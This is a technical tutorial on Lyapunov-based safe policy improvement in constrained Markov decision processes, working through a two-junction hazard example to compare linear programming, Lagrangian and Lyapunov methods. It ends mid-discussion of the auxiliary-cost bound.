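# Lyapunov Functions for Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes

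## The problem: improving a policy without exceeding a cost limit on the way

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models sequential decisions under uncertainty. An agent tries to minimize one expected total cost while keeping the expected total of a second cost under a fixed limit. For a delivery robot, the first cost might be travel time and the second might be motor wear. The model comes from operations research. Eitan Altman's textbook on CMDPs includes a queueing example in which a controller has to balance throughput against delay.

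Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, adopted the model to state safety requirements. Learning adds a difficulty that a planner with a complete model of the environment does not face. The agent has to act in order to learn, so it runs many unfinished policies before it finds a good one, and a robot can damage its motors during any of them. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore defines the aim as finding the best policy at iteration *k* while satisfying the limit at every iteration from 0 to *k*.

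*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for improving a policy, starting from one that already respects the cost limit. The method replaces the limit on whole trajectories with one linear condition per state, so that each update produces another policy that respects the limit. Lyapunov functions come from control theory, where engineers use them to deduce how a whole system behaves from conditions they can check locally.

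### States, costs and the limit

Chow and colleagues study episodes that begin in a fixed state $x_0$ and reach a terminal state after at most $\overline{T}$ steps. In each non-terminal state $x$, the agent follows a policy $\pi$, picking action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|x)$, and the environment moves to a next state $x'$ with probability $P(x'|x,a)$. The policy depends only on the current state. This is sufficient because, if any policy respects the limit, some optimal policy has this form.

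Every step has two costs, neither of them negative. The objective cost $c(x,a)$ is the one to minimise. The constraint cost $d(x)$ depends on the state alone. Their expected totals from a state $x$ until the episode ends at time $T^*$ are

$$C_\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T^*-1}c(x_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,x,\pi\Big],\qquad D_\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T^*-1}d(x_t)\,\Big|\,x,\pi\Big].$$

The second of these is the constraint value function. With a threshold $d_0$, the CMDP problem is

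$$\min_\pi\; C_\pi(x_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_\pi(x_0)\le d_0,$$

and a policy is feasible if it satisfies the inequality. For tasks that never end, a discount factor $\gamma<1$ that multiplies the costs at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ keeps both totals finite, and the theory carries over.

One more piece of notation does most of the work later. For a policy $\pi$ and any per-step cost $h$, the Bellman operator turns a function $V$ of the state into another one:

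$$T_{\pi,h}[V](x)=\sum_a \pi(a|x)\Big[h(x,a)+\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,V(x')\Big].$$

If $V$ estimates the remaining cost, the operator returns the expected cost of one step under $\pi$ plus the expected value of $V$ at the next state. With $h=d$, repeated application converges to $D_\pi$, the operator's only fixed point that is zero at the terminal state. For a fixed $V$, the right-hand side is linear in the action probabilities at $x$.

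### Two junctions

Suppose an agent must pass two junctions, $s_1$ and $s_2$. At $s_1$ it can go around a hazard, $h_1$, at an objective cost of 4, or through it at an objective cost of 1. Both routes lead to $s_2$, where it can go around a second hazard, $h_2$, at an objective cost of 7, or through it at an objective cost of 1. The episode then ends. Each visit to a hazard has a constraint cost of 1 and adds no objective cost of its own. The threshold $d_0$ is 0.5.

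If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of going through at the first and second junctions, the expected objective cost is $11-3p_1-6p_2$ and the expected constraint cost is $p_1+p_2$.

| Policy | Objective cost | Constraint cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around both hazards | 11 | 0 | yes |
| Through $h_1$ half the time, around $h_2$ | 9.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Around $h_1$, through $h_2$ half the time | 8 | 0.5 | yes |
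| Around $h_1$, always through $h_2$ | 5 | 1 | no |
| Through both hazards | 2 | 2 | no |

Each unit of constraint cost lowers the expected cost by 6 at the second junction and by only 3 at the first, so the best feasible policy spends the whole budget on $h_2$ and has an expected cost of 8. To do this, it must choose randomly between entering $h_2$ and going around it. The only feasible deterministic policy goes around both hazards and costs 11.

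### What a limit on an expectation covers

Under the best policy, half the episodes contain no hazard visit and the other half contain one, which is twice the threshold. No single episode can have a constraint cost of 0.5. The limit bounds the average over episodes, so individual episodes can far exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The policy's mean cost of 10 is well under a budget of 25, even though the cost in those ten episodes is four times the budget.

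The limit also applies only at $x_0$, not at every state, and an agent that has just entered $h_2$ faces a constraint value of 1. This can lead to absurd behavior in states that the agent seldom reaches. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the example of someone who may win a lottery and wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time in expectation. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the money after a win, because ruin after a win is so improbable from the starting point that it adds very little to the expectation.

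For these reasons Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put a limit on expected total cost in the weakest of their three levels of safety, below constraints that hold with a stated probability and constraints that hold at every step without exception. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations, including stricter ones such as a requirement that the total stay under the threshold with probability one. They say the expected total is popular because it is a value function like the objective, so existing methods for value functions apply to it. That makes the formulation convenient, but anyone who adopts it should check that an average is what they care about.

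### Counting visits and bounding the chance of any visit

This form of constraint can also limit the time an agent spends in a hazardous region. If $d(x)=1$ inside the region and 0 elsewhere, $D_\pi(x_0)$ is the expected number of steps spent there. The two junctions use this encoding.

A limit on the probability of *ever* entering the region must count only the first visit, so Chow and colleagues add a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 after the first hazardous state. The new constraint cost is the flag times the old cost. An episode's total cost is then 1 if the agent ever enters the region and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of entering. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, get the same result without a flag in problems where an error ends the episode, by assigning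 a cost of 1 only once, when the agent leaves the error state.

The expected number of visits is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a policy that keeps the expected number under $d_0$ also keeps the probability under $d_0$. The converse fails, and the two limits can lead to quite different behaviour. Suppose the agent at the junctions must keep its probability of ever meeting a hazard at or below 0.5. Its best policy is then to go through $h_1$ half the time. After it does, the flag is down and visiting $h_2$ does not add to the probability, so it goes through $h_2$ as well, for a total cost of 2. Otherwise it goes around both, for a cost of 11. The expected cost falls from 8 to 6.5, but the expected number of hazard visits doubles to 1. A designer should therefore count visits if every collision matters, and use the flag if the first collision is the disaster. *Towards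 Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same one-way implication for robots. It chooses per-step costs so that satisfying a cumulative limit is sufficient to satisfy a probabilistic one, and notes that the two formulations are not equivalent.

### Why ordinary dynamic programming does not apply

Without the cost limit, dynamic programming solves the problem backwards. It finds the best action at the last decision, then at the one before, and each action is best no matter how the agent reached that state. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it requires that the choices at one state do not restrict the choices at another.

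A shared budget removes that independence. The agent at $s_2$ may go through $h_2$ half the time if it always goes around $h_1$, but not if it already goes through $h_1$ on half its trips. Allowing 0.5 at each junction separately would give a total of 1, which is over the budget.

Chong and colleagues analyse an older example, due to Moshe Haviv, in which part of the cost is outside the agent's control. Half the time, the agent lands in a region where it spends 20% of its steps in bad states whatever it does. The other half of the time, it reaches a state $y$ and can choose a reward of 20 per step with 10% bad states, or a reward of 10 with fewer. The limit on the expected share of bad steps is 12.5%. The higher-reward option meets this limit when judged from $y$, but judged from the start it gives $0.5\times 20\%+0.5\times 10\%=15\%$, which is over the limit. Chong and colleagues prove that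 a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit at $y$ is lowered to what the rest of the policy leaves available, here 5%. But their formula for the lowered limit uses the optimal policy, which is not yet known.

In a constrained MDP, the best policy can depend on where the agent is likely to start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory of CMDPs, describes a problem with two states, left and right, where moving right helps the objective but hurts the constraint. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best policy stays there with probability 1/3. If it starts there with probability 0.9, the best policy stays with probability 8/9. An unconstrained problem always has a single policy that is best from every starting state, but this problem has none. A method that works state by state therefore needs an allowance for each state,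 fixed in advance, which the Lyapunov function will supply.

### The linear programme over visit counts

When the model is finite and its transition probabilities are available, a different choice of variables removes the difficulty. Let $\rho(x,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the agent is in state $x$ and takes action $a$. Both expected totals are linear in these counts, and so the problem becomes a linear programme:

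$$\min_{\rho\ge 0}\;\sum_{x,a}\rho(x,a)\,c(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{x,a}\rho(x,a)\,d(x)\le d_0,$$

$$\sum_a\rho(x,a)=\mathbf{1}\{x=x_0\}+\sum_{x',a'}P(x|x',a')\,\rho(x',a')\quad\text{for every non-terminal } x.$$

The last line requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters or starts in it. Dividing the counts at a state by their sum recovers the policy, $\pi(a|x)=\rho(x,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(x,a')$. At the junctions, the solver returns a count of 1 for going around at $s_1$ and 0.5 for each action at $s_2$, which is the coin toss found above. With a single limit, a corner solution has at most one more positive count than there are states, so the agent never needs to randomise in more than one state. Allowing randomisation also keeps the problem tractable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set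 of limits is NP-hard in general.

This is the method to use for a small known model, and it returns the exact optimum without intermediate policies that might exceed the cost limit. However, Chow and colleagues estimate that the computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of states times the cube of the number of actions. They also see no clear way to extend the programme to continuous states or to an agent that does not know $P$.

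### The Lagrangian method

Learning systems more often use a penalty. The Lagrangian method attaches a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ to the constraint and looks for a saddle point of

$$C_\pi(x_0)+\lambda\,\big(D_\pi(x_0)-d_0\big),$$

minimising over policies and maximising over $\lambda$. For any fixed $\lambda$ the inner problem is an ordinary one with per-step cost $c+\lambda d$, so dynamic programming or any standard learning algorithm can handle it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violation: it rises when the agent overspends and can fall when the agent is cautious. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that under suitable conditions the linear programmes behind this approach have no duality gap, meaning that the right price yields the right optimal value.

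Even the correct Lagrange multiplier may not identify the optimal policy. At the junctions, the agent goes through both hazards if the multiplier is below 3, always goes through only $h_2$ if it is between 3 and 6, and avoids both if it is above 6. At exactly 6, every value of $p_2$ from 0 to 1 gives the same penalised total of 8. The tied policies include both the optimum and the infeasible policy that always goes through $h_2$. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which no weighted sum of the rewards induces the desired policy.

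The policies run on the way to the saddle point matter more here. The procedure starts with $\lambda=0.25$. Each round, it solves for the best policy and adds the excess over the limit, $D_\pi(x_0)-0.5$, to $\lambda$. The first two policies go through both hazards and the next six always go through $h_2$, so all eight break the limit. The ninth, at $\lambda=6.25$, is the first feasible one, and its cost is 11. From then on, $\lambda$ alternates between 5.75 and 6.25, and the agent alternates between always entering $h_2$ and never entering it. Averaged over rounds, the cost and the constraint value are correct, at 8 and 0.5, but the agent never runs the optimal policy.

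Smaller steps and gradual policy updates reduce the oscillation without removing its cause. Stooke and colleagues point out that the standard update of the Lagrange multiplier accumulates past violations, like an integral controller, and that such controllers tend to overshoot and oscillate. The convergence proofs they cite also require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. They damp the oscillation by adding terms that respond to the current violation and its trend. Plain Lagrangian baselines still oscillate markedly in recent experiments, such as those in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

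Starting from a safe policy does not help either, because the update does not use that policy. If the agent starts by going around both hazards, with the Lagrange multiplier at 4, the next policy goes through $h_2$ on every trip and incurs twice the permitted constraint cost.

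## Turning the limit into one linear constraint per state

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system so that the number does not grow as the system runs. Energy has this property in many physical systems. A ball rolling on a flat surface loses kinetic energy to friction, so an engineer can conclude, without working out the ball's path, that it will stop. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this example and add that the engineer may still not know where or when the ball will stop.

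*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) gives the usual definition of a Lyapunov function, which is zero at a desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increasing along the system's path. A system that starts where the function equals 5 can therefore never reach a state where it equals 6. An engineer can prove this for the whole run by checking a single step from each state. A CMDP needs the same kind of shortcut because its limit applies to a whole trajectory, while an agent chooses one action at a time.

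### From stable machines to cost limits

Perkins and Barto brought the idea into reinforcement learning by restricting what the agent may do. A designer picks a function $L$ and a few controllers, each of which lowers $L$ by at least a fixed amount $\Delta$ at every step until the system reaches a target region. The agent learns only when to switch between controllers. If $L=10$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the system reaches the target within 20 steps, even if the agent switches at random. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let the agent change the controller itself. They use a Lyapunov function to estimate the region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy returns the system to its target without leaving the set. Their algorithm starts with a policy that works near the target, then uses data gathered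 inside the region to improve the policy and enlarge the region. In simulation, it improved a neural-network policy for balancing a pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

Both methods need someone to supply a suitable $L$, and Perkins and Barto concede that finding one may be hard. Chow and colleagues object that earlier work crafted these functions by hand, without principled guidelines. That is a little unfair to Berkenkamp and colleagues, whose theory takes $L$ as given but whose experiments use a value function that the learning algorithm computes anyway. A value function qualifies because the remaining cost falls at each step by exactly the cost just incurred, so it keeps falling if every step taken outside the target has a positive cost.

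Chow and colleagues apply this reasoning to the constraint cost. For a feasible baseline policy $\pi_B$, the constraint value function satisfies

$$D_{\pi_B}(x)=d(x)+\sum_a\pi_B(a|x)\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,D_{\pi_B}(x'),$$

so the expected constraint cost still to come falls by $d(x)$ with each step. They compute $L$ from this function, which exists for every CMDP and every baseline, so nobody has to invent an energy for a warehouse or a grid of obstacles. The purpose changes too. $L$ now tracks a budget, and the agent need not return to any particular state. The guarantee is also of a different kind. Perkins and Barto can promise that every run reaches the target, whereas the CMDP limit holds only on average.

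### The conditions on L

Chow and colleagues require $L$ to be non-negative and to satisfy three conditions:

$$T_{\pi_B,d}[L](x)\le L(x)\;\text{ at every non-terminal } x,\qquad L(x_{\text{Term}})=0,\qquad L(x_0)\le d_0.$$

We can read $L(x)$ as an allowance for the rest of the episode, starting from $x$. The first condition requires the allowance at $x$ to cover the constraint cost at $x$ plus the expected allowance at the next state if the agent follows the baseline. The second sets the allowance to zero once the episode is over. The third keeps the allowance at the start within the threshold.

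Only the expected value of $L$ has to fall, so $L$ can rise in a particular episode. Suppose the baseline goes through hazard $h_1$ half the time at junction $s_1$ and always goes around $h_2$ at junction $s_2$. Its constraint value function is 0.5 at $s_1$, 1 at $h_1$, 0 at $s_2$ and 1 at $h_2$. From $s_1$, the allowance $L$ rises to 1 if the agent enters the hazard and falls to 0 if it goes around, so its average under the baseline is still 0.5.

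A feasible baseline always has at least one Lyapunov function, because its own $D$ is a valid $L$. $D$ meets the first condition with equality, is zero at the end, and is at most $d_0$ at the start because the baseline is feasible.

For tasks without an end, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the expected next allowance by the discount factor $\gamma$ and drops the condition at the terminal state. The rest of the argument stays the same.

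### The induced policy set and the proof of feasibility

Given an $L$, the agent looks for a better policy among those that respect the same allowances. The induced policy set $\mathcal F_L$ contains every policy $\pi$ for which

$$T_{\pi,d}[L](x)\le L(x)\quad\text{at every non-terminal } x.$$

This is the first condition on $L$ with the new policy in place of the baseline. The set contains the baseline, so it is never empty, and every policy in it is feasible.

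1. Take any $\pi$ in $\mathcal F_L$. One application of its Bellman operator does not raise $L$ at any state, so $T_{\pi,d}[L]\le L$.
2. The operator preserves order. If $V\le W$ at every state, then $T_{\pi,d}[V]\le T_{\pi,d}[W]$, because the operator averages the next-state values with weights that are never negative. Applying it to both sides of step 1 gives $T_{\pi,d}^2[L]\le T_{\pi,d}[L]\le L$. After $k$ applications, $T_{\pi,d}^k[L]\le L$.
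3. Applying the operator $k$ times amounts to following $\pi$ for $k$ steps, adding up the constraint cost, and then adding the allowance at the state reached:

$$T_{\pi,d}^k[L](x)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}d(x_t)+L(x_k)\,\Big|\,x,\pi\Big],$$

   where $d$ counts as zero once the episode has ended.

4. After at most $\overline T$ steps the agent is in the terminal state, where $L$ is zero. Only the accumulated cost remains, and its expectation is $D_\pi(x)$. Hence $D_\pi(x)\le L(x)$ at every state.
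5. At the start, $D_\pi(x_0)\le L(x_0)\le d_0$, so $\pi$ is feasible.

Step 4 relies on the bound $\overline T$ on episode length, which must hold for every stationary policy. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem restrictive but argue that most learning algorithms already cut episodes off after a fixed time. With discounting, the factor $\gamma^k$ in front of $L(x_k)$ shrinks to zero and serves the same purpose as the terminal state.

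Because the new policy is feasible, it can serve as the next baseline. The agent computes a new $L$ from it and updates again. If the first policy stays within the limit and every calculation is exact, every later policy also stays within it, which the Lagrangian method does not guarantee.

### A bound at every state

The CMDP requires a bound on $D_\pi$ only at $x_0$, but step 4 bounds it at every state, which can be useful. In the lottery example, if the baseline acts sensibly after a win and $L$ stays small in those states, no policy in the induced set can make ruin likely there, however unlikely the win.

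However, the induced set can exclude good policies. In the earlier example, the baseline goes through $h_1$ half the time, and $L$ equals the baseline's own $D$. The allowance at $s_2$ is 0, so every policy in the induced set must go around $h_2$. The optimal policy goes through $h_2$ half the time, so its constraint value at $s_2$ is 0.5. This exceeds the allowance, so the update cannot select that policy. Chow and colleagues say that the induced set need not contain an optimal policy in general, and much of their theory concerns how to build an $L$ whose set does contain one.

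### The constraint as a linear inequality

To use the induced set in an algorithm, Chow and colleagues write its defining condition in terms of action probabilities. They first describe $L$ as a value function with an extra cost. Let $\epsilon(x)\ge 0$ be the auxiliary cost, an amount added to the constraint cost at $x$, and let

$$L(x)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T^*-1}\big(d(x_t)+\epsilon(x_t)\big)\,\Big|\,x,\pi_B\Big].$$

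Every function that meets the conditions can be written this way, with $\epsilon(x)$ equal to the gap $L(x)-T_{\pi_B,d}[L](x)$. At the initial state, $L(x_0)$ equals $D_{\pi_B}(x_0)$ plus the expected total auxiliary cost under the baseline. The third condition therefore requires this total to be no more than the slack, the part of the budget that the baseline leaves unused.

Next comes the state-action Lyapunov function, which gives the allowance needed if the agent takes action $a$ at $x$ and then follows the baseline:

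$$Q_L(x,a)=d(x)+\epsilon(x)+\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,L(x').$$

Averaging $Q_L$ over the baseline's action probabilities gives $L(x)$. Averaging it over the new policy's probabilities gives $T_{\pi,d}[L](x)+\epsilon(x)$. Substituting both into $T_{\pi,d}[L](x)\le L(x)$ produces the Lyapunov constraint:

$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)\big)\,Q_L(x,a)\;\le\;\epsilon(x).$$

The new probabilities $\pi(a|x)$ are the only unknowns, as the baseline's probabilities $\pi_B(a|x)$ are given. $Q_L(x,a)$ is the constraint cost assigned to action $a$ at state $x$. The left-hand side is the increase in average constraint cost when the agent switches from the baseline's probabilities to the new ones, and the auxiliary cost $\epsilon(x)$ is the largest increase allowed at that state. If the agent keeps the baseline's probabilities, the left-hand side is zero and the constraint holds.

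The terms $d(x)$ and $\epsilon(x)$ inside $Q_L$ do not depend on the action, and both sets of probabilities sum to one, so these terms cancel in the difference. Actions therefore differ only in the expected allowance at the next state. At a junction, for example, choosing to enter a hazard does not change $d(x)$, but it raises the expected allowance because $L$ is larger at the hazard.

### Why the agent can check each state separately

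The original limit couples the decisions at different states. For example, if entering $h_1$ ended the episode, the expected constraint cost from the start would be $p_1+(1-p_1)p_2$. This contains the product $p_1p_2$, so whether a given $p_1$ is acceptable depends on $p_2$. In a larger problem, the products include factors from every state along the path.

The Lyapunov constraint removes the products by fixing $L$ before the update begins. The true future constraint cost depends on what the new policy does later, but $L(x')$ has already been computed from the baseline, so the only unknowns in the inequality at $x$ are the action probabilities at $x$. The agent can choose them by solving a small linear programme whose coefficients do not depend on choices at other states. The programme minimises the expected objective cost subject to this inequality and the requirement that the probabilities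 are non-negative and sum to one.

When the agent builds $L$, the Lyapunov conditions rule out a hazard probability of 0.5 at both junctions, which would break the limit. To permit $p_2=0.5$, the allowance at $s_2$ must be at least 0.5. The allowance at $h_1$ must then be at least 1.5, since it covers one hazard visit and everything that may follow at $s_2$. Permitting $p_1=0.5$ as well would require

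$$L(s_1)\ge 0.5\times1.5+0.5\times0.5=1,$$

which breaks the condition $L(s_1)\le 0.5$. No valid $L$ allows both choices. The allowance at an early state already includes the allowances at the states after it, so the agent can decide at each junction separately without spending the same budget twice.

### Where the first feasible policy comes from

Everything so far assumes a feasible baseline. When the agent has the model, it can find one by minimising the constraint cost alone. Chow and colleagues suggest this and do it in their planning experiments. This is an ordinary problem with one cost and no limit, so dynamic programming solves it. The resulting policy has the lowest possible constraint value at every state and leaves as much slack as any policy can. It may do badly on the objective, as the policy of going around both hazards does at the junctions.

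The calculation also shows whether the problem has a solution. Suppose the detour around $h_2$ were so slippery that the agent slid into the hazard on 60% of its attempts. Even the most cautious policy would then have a constraint value of 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, so no feasible policy would exist. The designer would have to raise the threshold, give the agent safer actions, or change the task.

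The agent may also lack a feasible policy even though one exists. The method cannot start from an infeasible baseline $\pi_B$, because no Lyapunov function exists for it. If some $L$ satisfied the first two conditions, the five steps of the proof above would give $L(x_0)\ge D_{\pi_B}(x_0)>d_0$, which contradicts the third condition. The agent must first reduce its constraint cost, and Chow and colleagues' 2019 paper includes a safeguard update that does only this. Until this update succeeds, the agent runs policies that break the limit, as happens in some of the experiments.

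An agent without a model cannot minimise the constraint cost in advance, because it does not know where its actions lead. It needs a safe policy from elsewhere, such as an existing controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who have the same need, propose designing the first policy from an approximate physical model, since most such models are accurate near the operating point. They warn that this policy is not safe throughout the state space. For a CMDP, the designer similarly has to establish before learning begins that the controller's expected constraint cost from $x_0$ is below $d_0$.

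### The simplest choice leaves the whole budget unspent

The simplest Lyapunov function is the baseline's own $D$, which corresponds to an auxiliary cost of zero at every state. The cautious baseline that goes around both hazards never incurs a constraint cost, so the slack is the full 0.5. This baseline's constraint value is 0 at both junctions and 1 at each hazard.

| State | Allowance $L$ | $Q_L$ for going around | $Q_L$ for going through | Lyapunov constraint |
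|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $p_1\le 0$ |
| $s_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $p_2\le 0$ |

At $s_1$, the baseline goes around with probability 1, so the left-hand side of the inequality is

$$(p_1-0)\times1+\big((1-p_1)-1\big)\times0=p_1,$$

and the right-hand side is the auxiliary cost, which is zero. The calculation at $s_2$ is the same. Both constraints forbid any chance of entering a hazard, so the baseline is the only policy in the induced set. The update returns it unchanged, with an objective cost of 11 although a feasible policy with a cost of 8 exists. Repeating the update does not help, because the next baseline is the same policy and produces the same $L$.

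With zero auxiliary cost, an update can still improve the objective, but only in ways that add no constraint cost. If a second detour around $h_2$ were equally safe and had an objective cost of 6 instead of 7, its $Q_L$ would also be 0. The agent would switch to it, and the total would fall to 10.

The problem is most severe when the baseline is the easiest one to compute, a policy that already minimises the constraint cost at every state. Any action that needs a larger allowance than the baseline then violates the constraint, and no action needs a smaller one. The induced set therefore contains only policies with the same constraint cost as the baseline, however large the threshold is. Raising $d_0$ from 0.5 to 2 at the junctions would make it feasible to go through both hazards every time, at an objective cost of 2, but the table above would not change. The threshold affects the update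 only through the auxiliary cost $\epsilon$, so the agent can use the slack only if $\epsilon$ is positive at some state.

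## Choosing the Lyapunov function: where the unspent budget goes

Setting a positive auxiliary cost at a state uses up part of the slack, and the amount depends on how often the baseline goes there. Let $n_B(x)$ be the expected number of visits to $x$ per episode under the baseline. Adding $\epsilon(x)$ at that state raises $L(x_0)$ by $n_B(x)\,\epsilon(x)$, so the condition $L(x_0)\le d_0$ becomes

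$$\sum_x n_B(x)\,\epsilon(x)\;\le\;d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0).$$

Any non-negative $\epsilon$ within this limit keeps the update safe, so the choice of $\epsilon$ affects only which feasible policies the agent can reach in one update.

### What a positive auxiliary cost permits

Raising $\epsilon(x)$ loosens the Lyapunov constraint at $x$, where $\epsilon(x)$ is the right-hand side. But it also raises $L(x)$, so every action that leads to $x$ from an earlier state needs a larger allowance there.

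Both effects are easy to see at the two junctions. The cautious baseline visits $s_1$ and $s_2$ once each and never visits a hazard. The slack is 0.5, so the budget condition is $\epsilon(s_1)+\epsilon(s_2)\le 0.5$, and it places no limit on the auxiliary cost at $h_1$ or $h_2$. At $s_2$, going through the hazard needs an allowance of $L(h_2)=1+\epsilon(h_2)$ at the next state, and going around needs none. At $s_1$, going through needs $L(h_1)=1+\epsilon(h_1)+L(s_2)$, and going around needs $L(s_2)$. The two Lyapunov constraints are therefore

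$$p_1\le\frac{\epsilon(s_1)}{1+\epsilon(h_1)},\qquad p_2\le\frac{\epsilon(s_2)}{1+\epsilon(h_2)}.$$

Auxiliary cost at a junction lets the agent enter the hazard that follows, but placing that cost at the hazard itself only makes entry harder, because the agent has no decision to make once inside.

If $\epsilon$ is zero at both hazards, the designer can permit any pair of probabilities that add up to 0.5, including the optimal pair, $p_1=0$ and $p_2=0.5$. A suitable Lyapunov function therefore exists, but it is hard to find without first solving the CMDP.

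### The ideal auxiliary cost

Chow and colleagues start from an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and its constraint value function $D_{\pi^*}$. By their Lemma 1, some auxiliary cost, which may be negative at some states, makes $L$ equal to $D_{\pi^*}$ everywhere. Since $T_{\pi^*,d}[D_{\pi^*}]=D_{\pi^*}$, $\pi^*$ meets each constraint with equality and therefore belongs to the induced set of this $L$.

The required auxiliary cost is the amount by which $D_{\pi^*}$ fails to satisfy the baseline's own Bellman equation:

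$$\epsilon(x)=D_{\pi^*}(x)-T_{\pi_B,d}[D_{\pi^*}](x)=\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)\big)\sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,D_{\pi^*}(x').$$

The term $d(x)$ cancels because both policies pay it. What remains compares the future constraint cost after one step of the optimal policy with the future cost after one step of the baseline, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. (The appendix of the 2018 paper prints the difference between the two policies with the opposite sign. The slip is harmless for the bound below, which uses only the size of the difference.)

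At the junctions, $D_{\pi^*}$ is 0.5 at $s_1$ and $s_2$, 1.5 at $h_1$ and 1 at $h_2$. The cautious baseline and the optimal policy agree at $s_1$, so $\epsilon(s_1)=0$. At $s_2$ the optimal policy enters the hazard half the time and the baseline never does, which gives

$$\epsilon(s_2)=0.5\times1-0.5\times0=0.5.$$

The ideal choice is therefore to put the whole slack on $s_2$.

A negative value appears when the baseline spends the budget in the wrong place. Take the baseline that goes through $h_1$ half the time and around $h_2$. The formula gives

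$$\epsilon(s_1)=-0.5\times1.5+0.5\times0.5=-0.5,\qquad \epsilon(s_2)=0.5.$$

The ideal auxiliary cost moves 0.5 from $s_1$ to $s_2$, so its total is zero, which matches this baseline's slack. Chow and colleagues count the resulting $L$ as a Lyapunov function for the baseline, but it breaks the first condition of their definition because the baseline requires an allowance of 1 at $s_1$ and $L(s_1)$ is only 0.5. Their algorithms use non-negative auxiliary costs, so they cannot make this transfer. An update from this baseline therefore cannot reach the optimal policy, as the earlier example showed.

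The formula for $\epsilon$ also contains $\pi^*$ and $D_{\pi^*}$, which the agent is trying to find. Chow and colleagues concede that it is unclear in general how to construct $\epsilon$ without knowing the optimal policy in advance. *SCPO* (2023), which introduces safety critic policy optimization, repeats the point in its analysis of the Lyapunov approach.

### Replacing the ideal cost with a bound

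Since they cannot compute $\epsilon$, Chow and colleagues bound it. Define the total variation distance between the two policies at a state as half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi^*(a|x)-\pi_B(a|x)\big|.$$

It is 0 if the policies agree at $x$ and 1 if they never choose the same action there. The future constraint cost after any action is at most $\overline T D_{\max}$, where $\overline T$ is the length of the longest episode and $D_{\max}$ is the largest constraint cost of a single step. The formula for $\epsilon(x)$ multiplies such costs by differences in probability whose absolute values sum to $2\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$. Hence $\epsilon(x)$ lies between $-\epsilon^*(x)$ and $\epsilon^*(x)$, where

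$$\epsilon^*(x)=2\,\overline T\,D_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(x).$$

Chow and colleagues then build a candidate function $L_{\epsilon^*}$ with $\epsilon^*$ as the auxiliary cost. $L_{\epsilon^*}$ satisfies the first Lyapunov condition because $\epsilon^*$ is never negative, and it is at least $D_{\pi^*}$ at every state because $\epsilon^*$ is at least as large as the ideal cost. But if $\epsilon^*$ is too large, $L_{\epsilon^*}$ may exceed the budget at the initial state.

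At the junctions it is far more. The longest episode visits both junctions and both hazards, so $\overline T=4$, and $D_{\max}=1$. At $s_2$ the distance between the policies is 0.5, so

$$\epsilon^*(s_2)=2\times4\times1\times0.5=4,$$

eight times the ideal value of 0.5. The allowance at the start is then also 4, against a threshold of 0.5. If the agent used this function anyway, the constraint at $s_2$ would be $p_2\le 4$, which rules out nothing. The agent could go through $h_2$ on every trip and incur twice the permitted constraint cost.

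### When the bound is small enough

Assumption 1 of the 2018 paper rules out such cases by requiring the baseline to be close to the optimal policy:

$$\max_x\epsilon^*(x)\;\le\;D_{\max}\cdot\min\left\{\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\overline T D_{\max}},\;\frac{\overline T D_{\max}-\overline D}{\overline T D_{\max}+\overline D}\right\}.$$

Here $\overline D$ is the largest constraint value of any policy at any state. The minimum contains two requirements because the proof must establish two facts.

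The fraction containing the slack keeps the candidate within the threshold because an episode has at most $\overline T$ steps. If $\epsilon^*$ is at most the slack divided by $\overline T$ at every state, the expected total of $\epsilon^*$ over an episode cannot exceed the slack.

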